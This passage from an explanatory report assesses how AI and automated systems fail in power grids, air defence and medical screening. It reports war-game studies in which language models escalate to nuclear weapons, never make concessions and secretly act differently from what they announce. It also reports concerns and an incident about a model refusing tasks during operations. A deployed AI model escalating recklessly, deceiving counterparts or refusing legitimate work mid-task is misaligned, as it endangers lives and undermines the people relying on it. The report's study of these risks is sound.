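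NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains the sequence. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's large power networks.)

1. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a lasting short circuit.
2. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried three times from each end to switch it back on. Customers nearby experienced six faults in 82 seconds.
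3. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection cleared it correctly. The local voltage briefly fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.
4. Data centres switched to their backup supplies to protect their computers.
5. Many also had a control that counts disturbances. Typically, three within a minute move the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand.

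The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and didn't return for hours. The frequency rose only slightly, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, but that the risk would grow as more data centres connected. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, which put the number of sites at 60, has a more alarming headline than these findings support.

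Trying to reconnect a line makes sense because some faults clear by themselves. Moving to backup after three disturbances also makes sense, because a fourth could damage equipment or interrupt customers' work. The combination caused the trouble, and the grid's operators had not anticipated it. The sites used several designs of backup system, but many shared a setting for the counting control, which can work with more than one design. An inventory of suppliers might well have missed this danger.

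The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, about 3,800 MW of demand switched to backup power after another 230-kilovolt line failed. The loss of a first wave of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to switch as well. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) The utility's timeline, published with Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), puts the waves 67 seconds apart. This was a common-cause failure that set off a cascade, even though each data centre had protected itself as designed.

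PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, inside the 30 that the rules allow. It was serving about 100,000 MW at the time and belongs to a much larger connected network. The same loss would be far harder for Britain's grid to absorb, since it is nearly seven times the largest loss of demand that NESO listed for 23 June.

### Rules for data centres

The rules have changed more slowly than the events have grown. NERC's review, published in January 2025, recommended that grid operators require computer models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand could disconnect at once, and agree how quickly it may reconnect. It left open whether NERC should regulate these customers. In February 2025, a second event removed another 1,500 MW of demand by PJM's count, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer, quoted in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose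 Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. In January 2026, a further NERC review examined similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines (NERC, 2026).

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December. Under the drafts described in Wharton's presentation, owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more, would have to register. Grid companies would have to set conditions for connecting such sites and collect data on when they disconnect and how they recover.

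The first set of requirements will not specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Until then, the data should at least let planners estimate how much demand could disconnect at the same time, but a site that reports its setting accurately can still disconnect after the third disturbance.

Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem, because their electronics disconnected them during minor faults. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019. PJM officials now want conditions in place before new data centres connect, when the grid operator still has the most influence over their design.

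### What US authorities have concluded about AI in grid operation

American authorities have so far been more interested in how AI could help run the grid than in its limits. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* answered a request from the US Department of Energy for information on how AI could improve the grid's reliability, security and planning. It concentrated on the potential benefits, particularly as the mix of power sources changes rapidly, but it is weak evidence about risk because the department had asked about benefits.

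The department's Office of Electricity also sponsored *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report that surveys progress and identifies applications that need more research and support. It is a guide for researchers, so an assessor shouldn't cite it as the department's approval of AI in control rooms.

The mandatory standards that NERC is drafting mention AI only as one of the things computing sites use electricity for, so they address the effect of its power demand. The drafts contain nothing about how a utility should test an AI assistant that it wants to put in its control room.

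### What a forecast-accuracy test would have missed

Suppose the company that supplies the batteries' price forecast tests it on a year of past nights, and it picks the cheapest half-hour on 95 nights in 100. That accuracy is good for households, but it can make the forecast more dangerous for the grid because more batteries will charge at the same time. If rival companies' forecasts had different errors, the batteries would start at different times and the surge would be smaller. The test also has the same weakness as the funds' validation, because it uses past prices, which can't change in response to the batteries.

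Testing the grid operator's demand forecast wouldn't reveal the surge either. Suppose the forecast predicts half-hour averages and accounts for the batteries perfectly. If they all start at exactly 2 a.m., the error is zero. If their start is spread evenly over the ten minutes around 2 a.m., the averages for the half hours before and after 2 a.m. each change by only 83 MW. NESO (2026) reported a demand forecasting error of 717 MW for February. The accuracy score would therefore be almost the same for a jump that might disconnect customers as for a rise that the grid could follow easily.

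In Virginia, a perfect forecast of the evening's demand would have been right only until the third disturbance, when data centres disconnected from the grid. NERC learned afterwards, by talking to data-centre owners, that a control had been counting the disturbances. An assessor can ask owners beforehand how many disturbances, within what time, make a site disconnect, and who decides when it reconnects. An assessor can ask a company that runs home batteries whether each device waits a random time before it switches, and whether one update could remove that delay from all of them.

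## An assessment for defence

Military systems face an opponent who looks for their weak points and can exploit a weakness in one AI tool wherever that tool is in use. Time is often short, and the opponent may run similar tools, so errors on one side can provoke errors on the other.

An opponent also changes what an error rate means. Suppose the tool that spots attacking drones for a group of air-defence batteries misses 1% of them in tests. (The figures for these batteries are illustrative.) In a raid of 200 drones, about two get through. If the opponent then finds a flight path on which the tool misses 90% and sends all 200 along it, about 180 get through, although the tool has not changed. If half the batteries had used a different tool that missed only 10% on that path, about 100 would have got through.

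A failure matrix built from ordinary cases, like the one described for the ambulance services, would not have predicted this, because an opponent doesn't choose cases at random. An assessor needs people to search for such a path before the enemy does. Stix and colleagues, who list the military among high-stakes settings for AI, recommend this adversarial testing, called red teaming, to find failures that could spread between connected systems.

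### From the sensor to the shot

The table follows one decision at an air-defence battery.

| Stage | What happens | Check when there is time | What is left when there isn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Radar picks up an approaching object | Another unit's radar confirms it | One radar's reading |
| AI advice | The tool labels the object hostile and recommends firing | An analyst looks at the evidence for the label | The label |
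| Commander | Approves or refuses | Headquarters says whether a friendly aircraft is due | Approving, or letting the time run out |
| Action | The battery fires | The crew aborts if new information arrives | Nothing |

Suppose the radar and the tool need 10 seconds, confirmation by another unit takes 20, a call to headquarters takes 25 and the commander's decision takes 5. An object that is 60 seconds away leaves just enough time for all four steps. One that is 30 seconds away leaves only 15 seconds for checking, which is too short for either outside check. The commander still decides, so the procedure formally has a "human in the loop", but the decision rests entirely on the tool's label.

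An assessor should therefore record how long each check on the map takes and find the warning time below which it can no longer be done. Faster AI may not help. If the tool saves five seconds but the call to headquarters still takes 25, there is still no time for the call when the warning is shorter than that. Commanders may also use the time saved to fire sooner.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

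The US Army's Patriot air- and missile-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing three crew members. Patriot's automation long predates today's AI, but the inquiries into the losses produced some of the most detailed public accounts of an automated weapon failing within its host system.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets that American units fired on, or nearly one in five.

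Patriot would have done very well in a test of missile defence alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The trouble was the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. If there were two million such occasions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken shot, the expected number of mistaken shots would be two. Yet at that rate, a test with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have a 99% chance of producing none.

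Other safeguards should have caught the mistakes. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, so that air defences can recognise them. The board found that this equipment had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. It was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support for a lasting fix.

Links to other units were also weak. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that one was poor. Planners tended to assume, however, that batteries, radar aircraft and warships routinely shared and compared what they saw. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. A map of what information each unit passed to the others would have shown the gap before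 the war.

That left the operators. The briefing says that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, which had weakened some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air. The Defense Science Board found that crews had learned to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. In the Tornado's case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army's own inquiry, which Hawley quotes, concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

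Hawley reports that the underlying fault had shown up in a series of operational tests, in which Patriot misclassified what it tracked. Developers assumed that operators would make up for this, and no one tested whether they could. Little of what the tests revealed reached training or procedures. When evaluators noticed human problems, others on the programme commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

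Hawley partly blames the way the Army organised its tests. The Army treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's, and testers often relied on questionnaires to measure it. But operators who don't know a system well can't report what they have failed to understand. Hawley says his own profession, which studies how soldiers and equipment fit together, also overlooked the problem.

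The Army was slow to learn the lesson. It later tested new Patriot software with a unit that had trained for it until the summer of 2006. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. The remedy for 2003 could therefore be fatal in a war with heavier missile attacks. An assessment should cover both ways of operating, who decides to switch between them, and what that person can see when deciding. If friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1, somebody should have the authority and the information to slow the system down.

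### Language models in simulated crises

Patriot crews chose whether to fire at one object. Language models can advise on much broader choices, such as how to respond to an ultimatum, and researchers have used war games to study the models' recommendations.

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

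Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models, though their makers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers showing their severity.

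| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which its actions reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, so the last column represents three cases. Gemini chose one of them deliberately. The other two came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more severe one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had already chosen something close to the top of the scale in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The opponent saw only the resulting action, not that it was an accident.

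In roughly 650 choices, no model took any of the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender. When the models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up.

Deadlines also mattered, at least for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Rival models had come to predict restraint from it, and some lost because they kept predicting it as time ran out. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a military buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often it used nuclear weapons in crises with them.

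One could object that the game rewards escalation no commander would accept. Every game had a winner, and a player who was losing at the deadline had nothing left to protect. The model didn't have to answer to a parliament or an ally, and nobody died. In games, human players also take risks they would never take in office.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 86% as a forecast, but it can't explain all the results. Lamparth and colleagues put human experts through the same kind of exercise, also with no real lives at stake, and the models were still more aggressive. The three models in Payne's games also behaved differently from one another under identical rules. Real crises, too, come with deadlines and instructions to prevail, and commanders are most likely to want advice under those conditions.

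If wording changes what a model recommends, better instructions might also restrain it. An assessor can test this with the planning tool a headquarters intends to use. Staff officers and the tool should work through the same crisis scenario, with and without a deadline, and under several versions of the instructions. If the officers sometimes recommend a concession and the tool never does, the commander should know that before relying on the tool's list of options.

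Similar tools on both sides could also speed up a crisis, much as the funds' shared limit sped up selling. Suppose each side's tool recommends going one step beyond the other's last move, and ten moves lead to war. Diplomats have 60 hours to intervene if staff take six hours to review each recommendation, but only one hour if commanders approve each in six minutes. Each recommendation might look like a measured response to the previous move, so both tools would probably pass a test that judges recommendations one at a time. Assessors can't inspect the other side's tool, but they can run two copies of their own side's tool against each other and count the moves before war.

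### When a supplier disappears

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) shows how quickly a military can lose access to a commercial model for reasons other than a technical fault.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that contractors had built it into their own products. The terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the defence department used the model.

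In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing among other things that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth held that no vendor should have a veto over the department.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
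| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its products removed within 180 days |
| 27 August | The California court rules that the government retaliated unlawfully, and strikes down a designation under one law |
| 25 September | A Washington appeals court upholds a separate designation under another law, by two votes to one |

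Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the removal order. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

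The courts disagreed less than their results suggest, because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The California court found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The appeals court held that the second law does not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted that the department reasonably feared lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency. The California court describes such a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped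 resolve the problem.

An assessor doesn't have to decide who was right. It is a hazard if a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, does a task that its developer considers beyond its abilities, or is withdrawn while units rely on it, whoever causes the withdrawal.

The effect of losing an AI tool depends on how much work the tool has been doing. Suppose an intelligence cell of five analysts, each working eight hours a day, has to read 300 reports daily. With the tool, each report takes six minutes, so the cell needs 30 of its 40 hours. Without it, each report takes 12 minutes and the cell needs 60 hours, so it would fall 100 reports behind every day unless it had eight analysts. With 180 days' notice, a headquarters could probably find three more analysts or move to another model, but with three days' notice during a campaign, it would have to choose which reports to leave unread.

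The department did not stop using Claude immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report in the Washington Post that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Little is public about how individual units have coped since.

A unit that switches to another model may have to wait for the new supplier to get security clearance. Anthropic's clearance for classified work had followed 18 months of vetting, three times as long as the removal order allowed. Even if the new supplier is already cleared, its model will make different mistakes, so analysts have to learn when to distrust it and the unit has to repeat its tests. Removing a supplier also concentrates dependence on those that remain. If four suppliers each serve a quarter of all units and one leaves, the concentration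 index rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and an opponent has one model fewer to study.

Some of the dependence is hard to see. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that the department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. In effect, it was taking an inventory after it had decided to withdraw them. Even a full list of products containing Claude would omit software that contractors had written with its help. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government said during the California case that the designation at issue there would not prohibit contractors from using Claude in this way. If Claude became unavailable, such software would keep running, but the people who maintain it might work more slowly.

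A unit can measure its dependence on an AI tool by switching the tool off without warning for a day during an exercise. The commander should record what stopped, what slowed down and which products relied on the same model. A supplier dispute, a cyberattack or a cut cable would each cut off access to the tool, so the result is useful whichever seems most likely.

### What military rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt, and retesting after changes to the system. It covers much of what Patriot lacked in 2003, such as adequate training, written procedures and displays that operators can readily understand.

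The directive has two limits that matter to an assessor. First, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts from this review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks. A system like Patriot may well qualify for the exemption, although the testing and training requirements would still apply. Second, the directive covers only weapons, so a language model that summarises intelligence or suggests plans may fall outside its requirements even if the commander follows every suggestion.

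British rules are broader in this respect. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence and throughout a system's life, and makes named senior people responsible for it. Under NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, member governments commit to testing an AI application's safety, security and robustness within a well-defined use, and to being able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't specify a test procedure.

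None of these documents limits how many units may depend on one model or sets a minimum time that a unit must be able to work without it. A defence ministry would have to add such requirements itself. The "any lawful use" clause makes the ministry's own testing more important. When a supplier restricts a model to the uses it considers safe, the buyer gets some information about where the model may fail. A buyer who removes those restrictions has to find this out through its own tests.

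### Assessing what is secret

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the public summary has three pages of findings. The Army's inquiries are also classified, and much of what the public knows about them comes from short extracts in Hawley's study. There is good reason for the secrecy, since a published list of the cases that an air-defence tool gets wrong would help an opponent.

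Secrecy also divides knowledge among the people who need it. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude but not how the military was using it. The department knew about the use but regarded the model as a black box, and an independent researcher would have known about neither the training nor the use.

The obvious assessors are people with security clearance who don't report to the programme they are assessing. The Defense Science Board had access to classified briefings and still criticised the Army's training and equipment, although several members of its task force worked for defence contractors. A ministry could let such a group see the failure matrix and the supplier inventory, and publish only the conclusions that wouldn't help an opponent. It could safely disclose, for example, whether crews had trained in the past year with the tool switched off, and whether anyone had tested the operators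 together with the software.

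## An assessment for medical diagnostics

When a diagnostic tool misses a disease, the patient usually goes home reassured, and the disease turns up months or years later, perhaps at another clinic where nobody connects it with the tool. If hundreds of hospitals use the same tool, each sees only a few such patients and may attribute the missed diagnoses to bad luck. An assessor therefore can't wait for complaints to find out whether a tool that worked where its developer tested it also works in the hospitals that bought it.

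### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 in this test, while the company's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare.

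Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) reports that the model missed 1,709 of those (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. That is about 6,900 stays with an alert, of which about 840 involved sepsis, so staff had roughly eight patients to consider for each real case. Only 7% of all sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed. That figure matters most to an assessor, because an alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient.

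Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, whereas the researchers used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering them. A test on old records would count that as a successful prediction.

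*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside validations of the first version at health systems other than Michigan produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's average or Michigan's result where its own AUC would fall in that range.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version performed better than the first in all four.

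| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they came too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's. The model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

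The last row exists because the model can't score a patient reliably in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% of cases means catching about 42% of them all. (Patients who arrive with sepsis may be easier for doctors to recognise unaided.)

Alerts are still a burden, because staff have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours. At three minutes each, a figure chosen for illustration, that would be one to two hours of work per case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

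The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it would not have counted a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed. Most research of this kind has the same limitation. The study also didn't measure whether the model saved lives. All four sites had trained the model locally, so the results may not hold for a hospital that doesn't.

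By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. An inventory that lists only "Epic sepsis model" would not show which version is in use.

### When the scanner changes

A diagnostic tool can get worse without anyone changing it. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) tested Mia, a commercial AI that reads mammograms, on 55,916 past screenings from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia gives each screening a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

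After the vendor calculated a new threshold from local data, a second problem appeared. The AI's recall rate jumped on four of the five scanners, each at a different time. The researchers checked the data stored with the images and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade to the scanners' own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 8–13% | 24–39% |
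| First human reader | 4–7% | 3–8% |

The AI had not changed, and the human readers did no worse on the new images. With a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, the AI's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would have found 277 of 303 cancers. The first reader found 261 but recalled only 5.4% of women.

In Scotland the shift would at least have been obvious, because clinics would have filled with healthy women. A shift in the other direction, where the AI flags too few mammograms, is more dangerous. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss simulation that applied one threshold to mammograms from three makes of scanner. Of the cancers that radiologists had found, the AI missed 12 of 33 on the Philips scanner, 2 of 62 on the Siemens and 2 of 20 on the GE. It flagged only 5% of the Philips mammograms,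 compared with 23.5% of the Siemens ones, so a manager who looked only at workload would have thought it was doing best on the Philips scanner.

A separate threshold for each make reduced the misses on the Philips scanner to eight, still about a quarter. The numbers are small, and the AI decided alone in the simulation, although its maker intends it to assist a human reader. But the result suggests that some scanners may be unsuitable for a given AI at any threshold.

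Scanners can also be a shared dependency. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI in England and found that it recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, a newer Hologic model, and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The Scottish scanners were also Selenia Dimensions. The two shifts may have different causes, but hospitals that buy AI from rival vendors could still have trouble at the same time if they use the same company's scanners. The inventory should therefore list each scanner, its software version and who can upgrade it.

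### AI as one of two readers

In many countries two people read every mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Britain's screening programme requires both readers to be human. Replacing one reader with AI would save scarce staff time, but the second reading would protect women only if the AI found cancers that the human missed.

Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with an AI, using mammograms from five English screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The human and the AI together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though the number of readings to settle disagreements rose by 60%. The balance is clearly favourable, but 35 of the 40 missed cancers were higher-risk.

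The simulation didn't test how people respond to the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human read each mammogram after the AI and missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them, but it had flagged the other 13, which the human dismissed. Earlier experiments found automation bias in mammogram readers, but these 13 cases show that readers also reject correct advice.

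An AI flag is easier to dismiss if it points to the wrong place. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a mammogram from a woman whose cancer appeared before her next screening, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58%. Few studies check where the flags point. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations and found that only one reported errors of location.

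A South Korean study, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, gives the counts needed to measure how often a human reader and an AI err on the same cases. It covers 454 women who had survived one breast cancer and developed another in the opposite breast.

| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
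| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

Of 454 cancers, the AI missed 183 and the radiologists missed 211. If their errors were unrelated, about 85 cancers would have been missed by both (183 × 211 / 454), but 145 were. The radiologists also missed nearly 80% of the cancers the AI missed. Error consistency, the measure used earlier for the ambulance tools, is 0.54, so the two readers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

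That overlap is probably higher than in ordinary screening. Doctors found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means because they didn't show up on the mammogram, so a second reader of the same image couldn't find them either. As with the skin-lesion models, part of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for everyone. For those women, a different kind of scan would help more than another reader.

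Some evidence also suggests that AI and human readers make different kinds of errors. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that only the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that only humans missed. The study covered 26 cancers on which AI and humans had disagreed, so it can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

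Better software won't necessarily reduce the overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that screening had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%. A buyer who saw only the first result would expect the update to catch more of the cancers human readers miss.

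### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that AI helps in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

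*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
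| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Some coverage, such as ecancer's, presented the first row as a 12% reduction. The difference is about 11 women per 53,000, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. There is firmer evidence that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers, which it did without more false alarms.

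*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists there also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

A health ministry could reasonably see these results as a reason to adopt AI, but they don't establish what would happen if the whole country used one product. MASAI tested a single system, Transpara, which Femtech Insider identifies as a ScreenPoint Medical product. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial isn't direct evidence for using AI as an independent second reader.

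The trial was also too short to provide much evidence about rare faults. It enrolled women for about 20 months. If a damaging scanner upgrade or AI update occurred once every ten years on average, the chance of one in that time would be only about 15%.

Adopting AI everywhere would also remove the control group, making a fault in the AI much harder to see. In the trial, half the women had standard screening, so a fault would have shown up as a difference between the groups. As an illustration, suppose a country has 50 screening centres, and each year 80 women at each centre have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram. The first reader finds 64 of the 80, and the AI catches half of the other 16, so the centre finds 72 a year, or six a month. Then an upgrade stops the AI from catching any of those eight.

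The centre now finds 5.3 cancers a month instead of six. Chance often moves a monthly count of six by two or three, so nobody there would notice. All 50 centres together would find 800 cancers in three months instead of 900, and chance would normally move that total by only about 30. A single centre would need more than 12 years to find that many. By the time the fault showed in the national total, the AI would have missed cancers in about 100 women, most of whom would not yet know they had the disease.

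### Recalls of AI devices

A medical device "recall" means that the maker withdraws or corrects the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Sixty of them were recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market.

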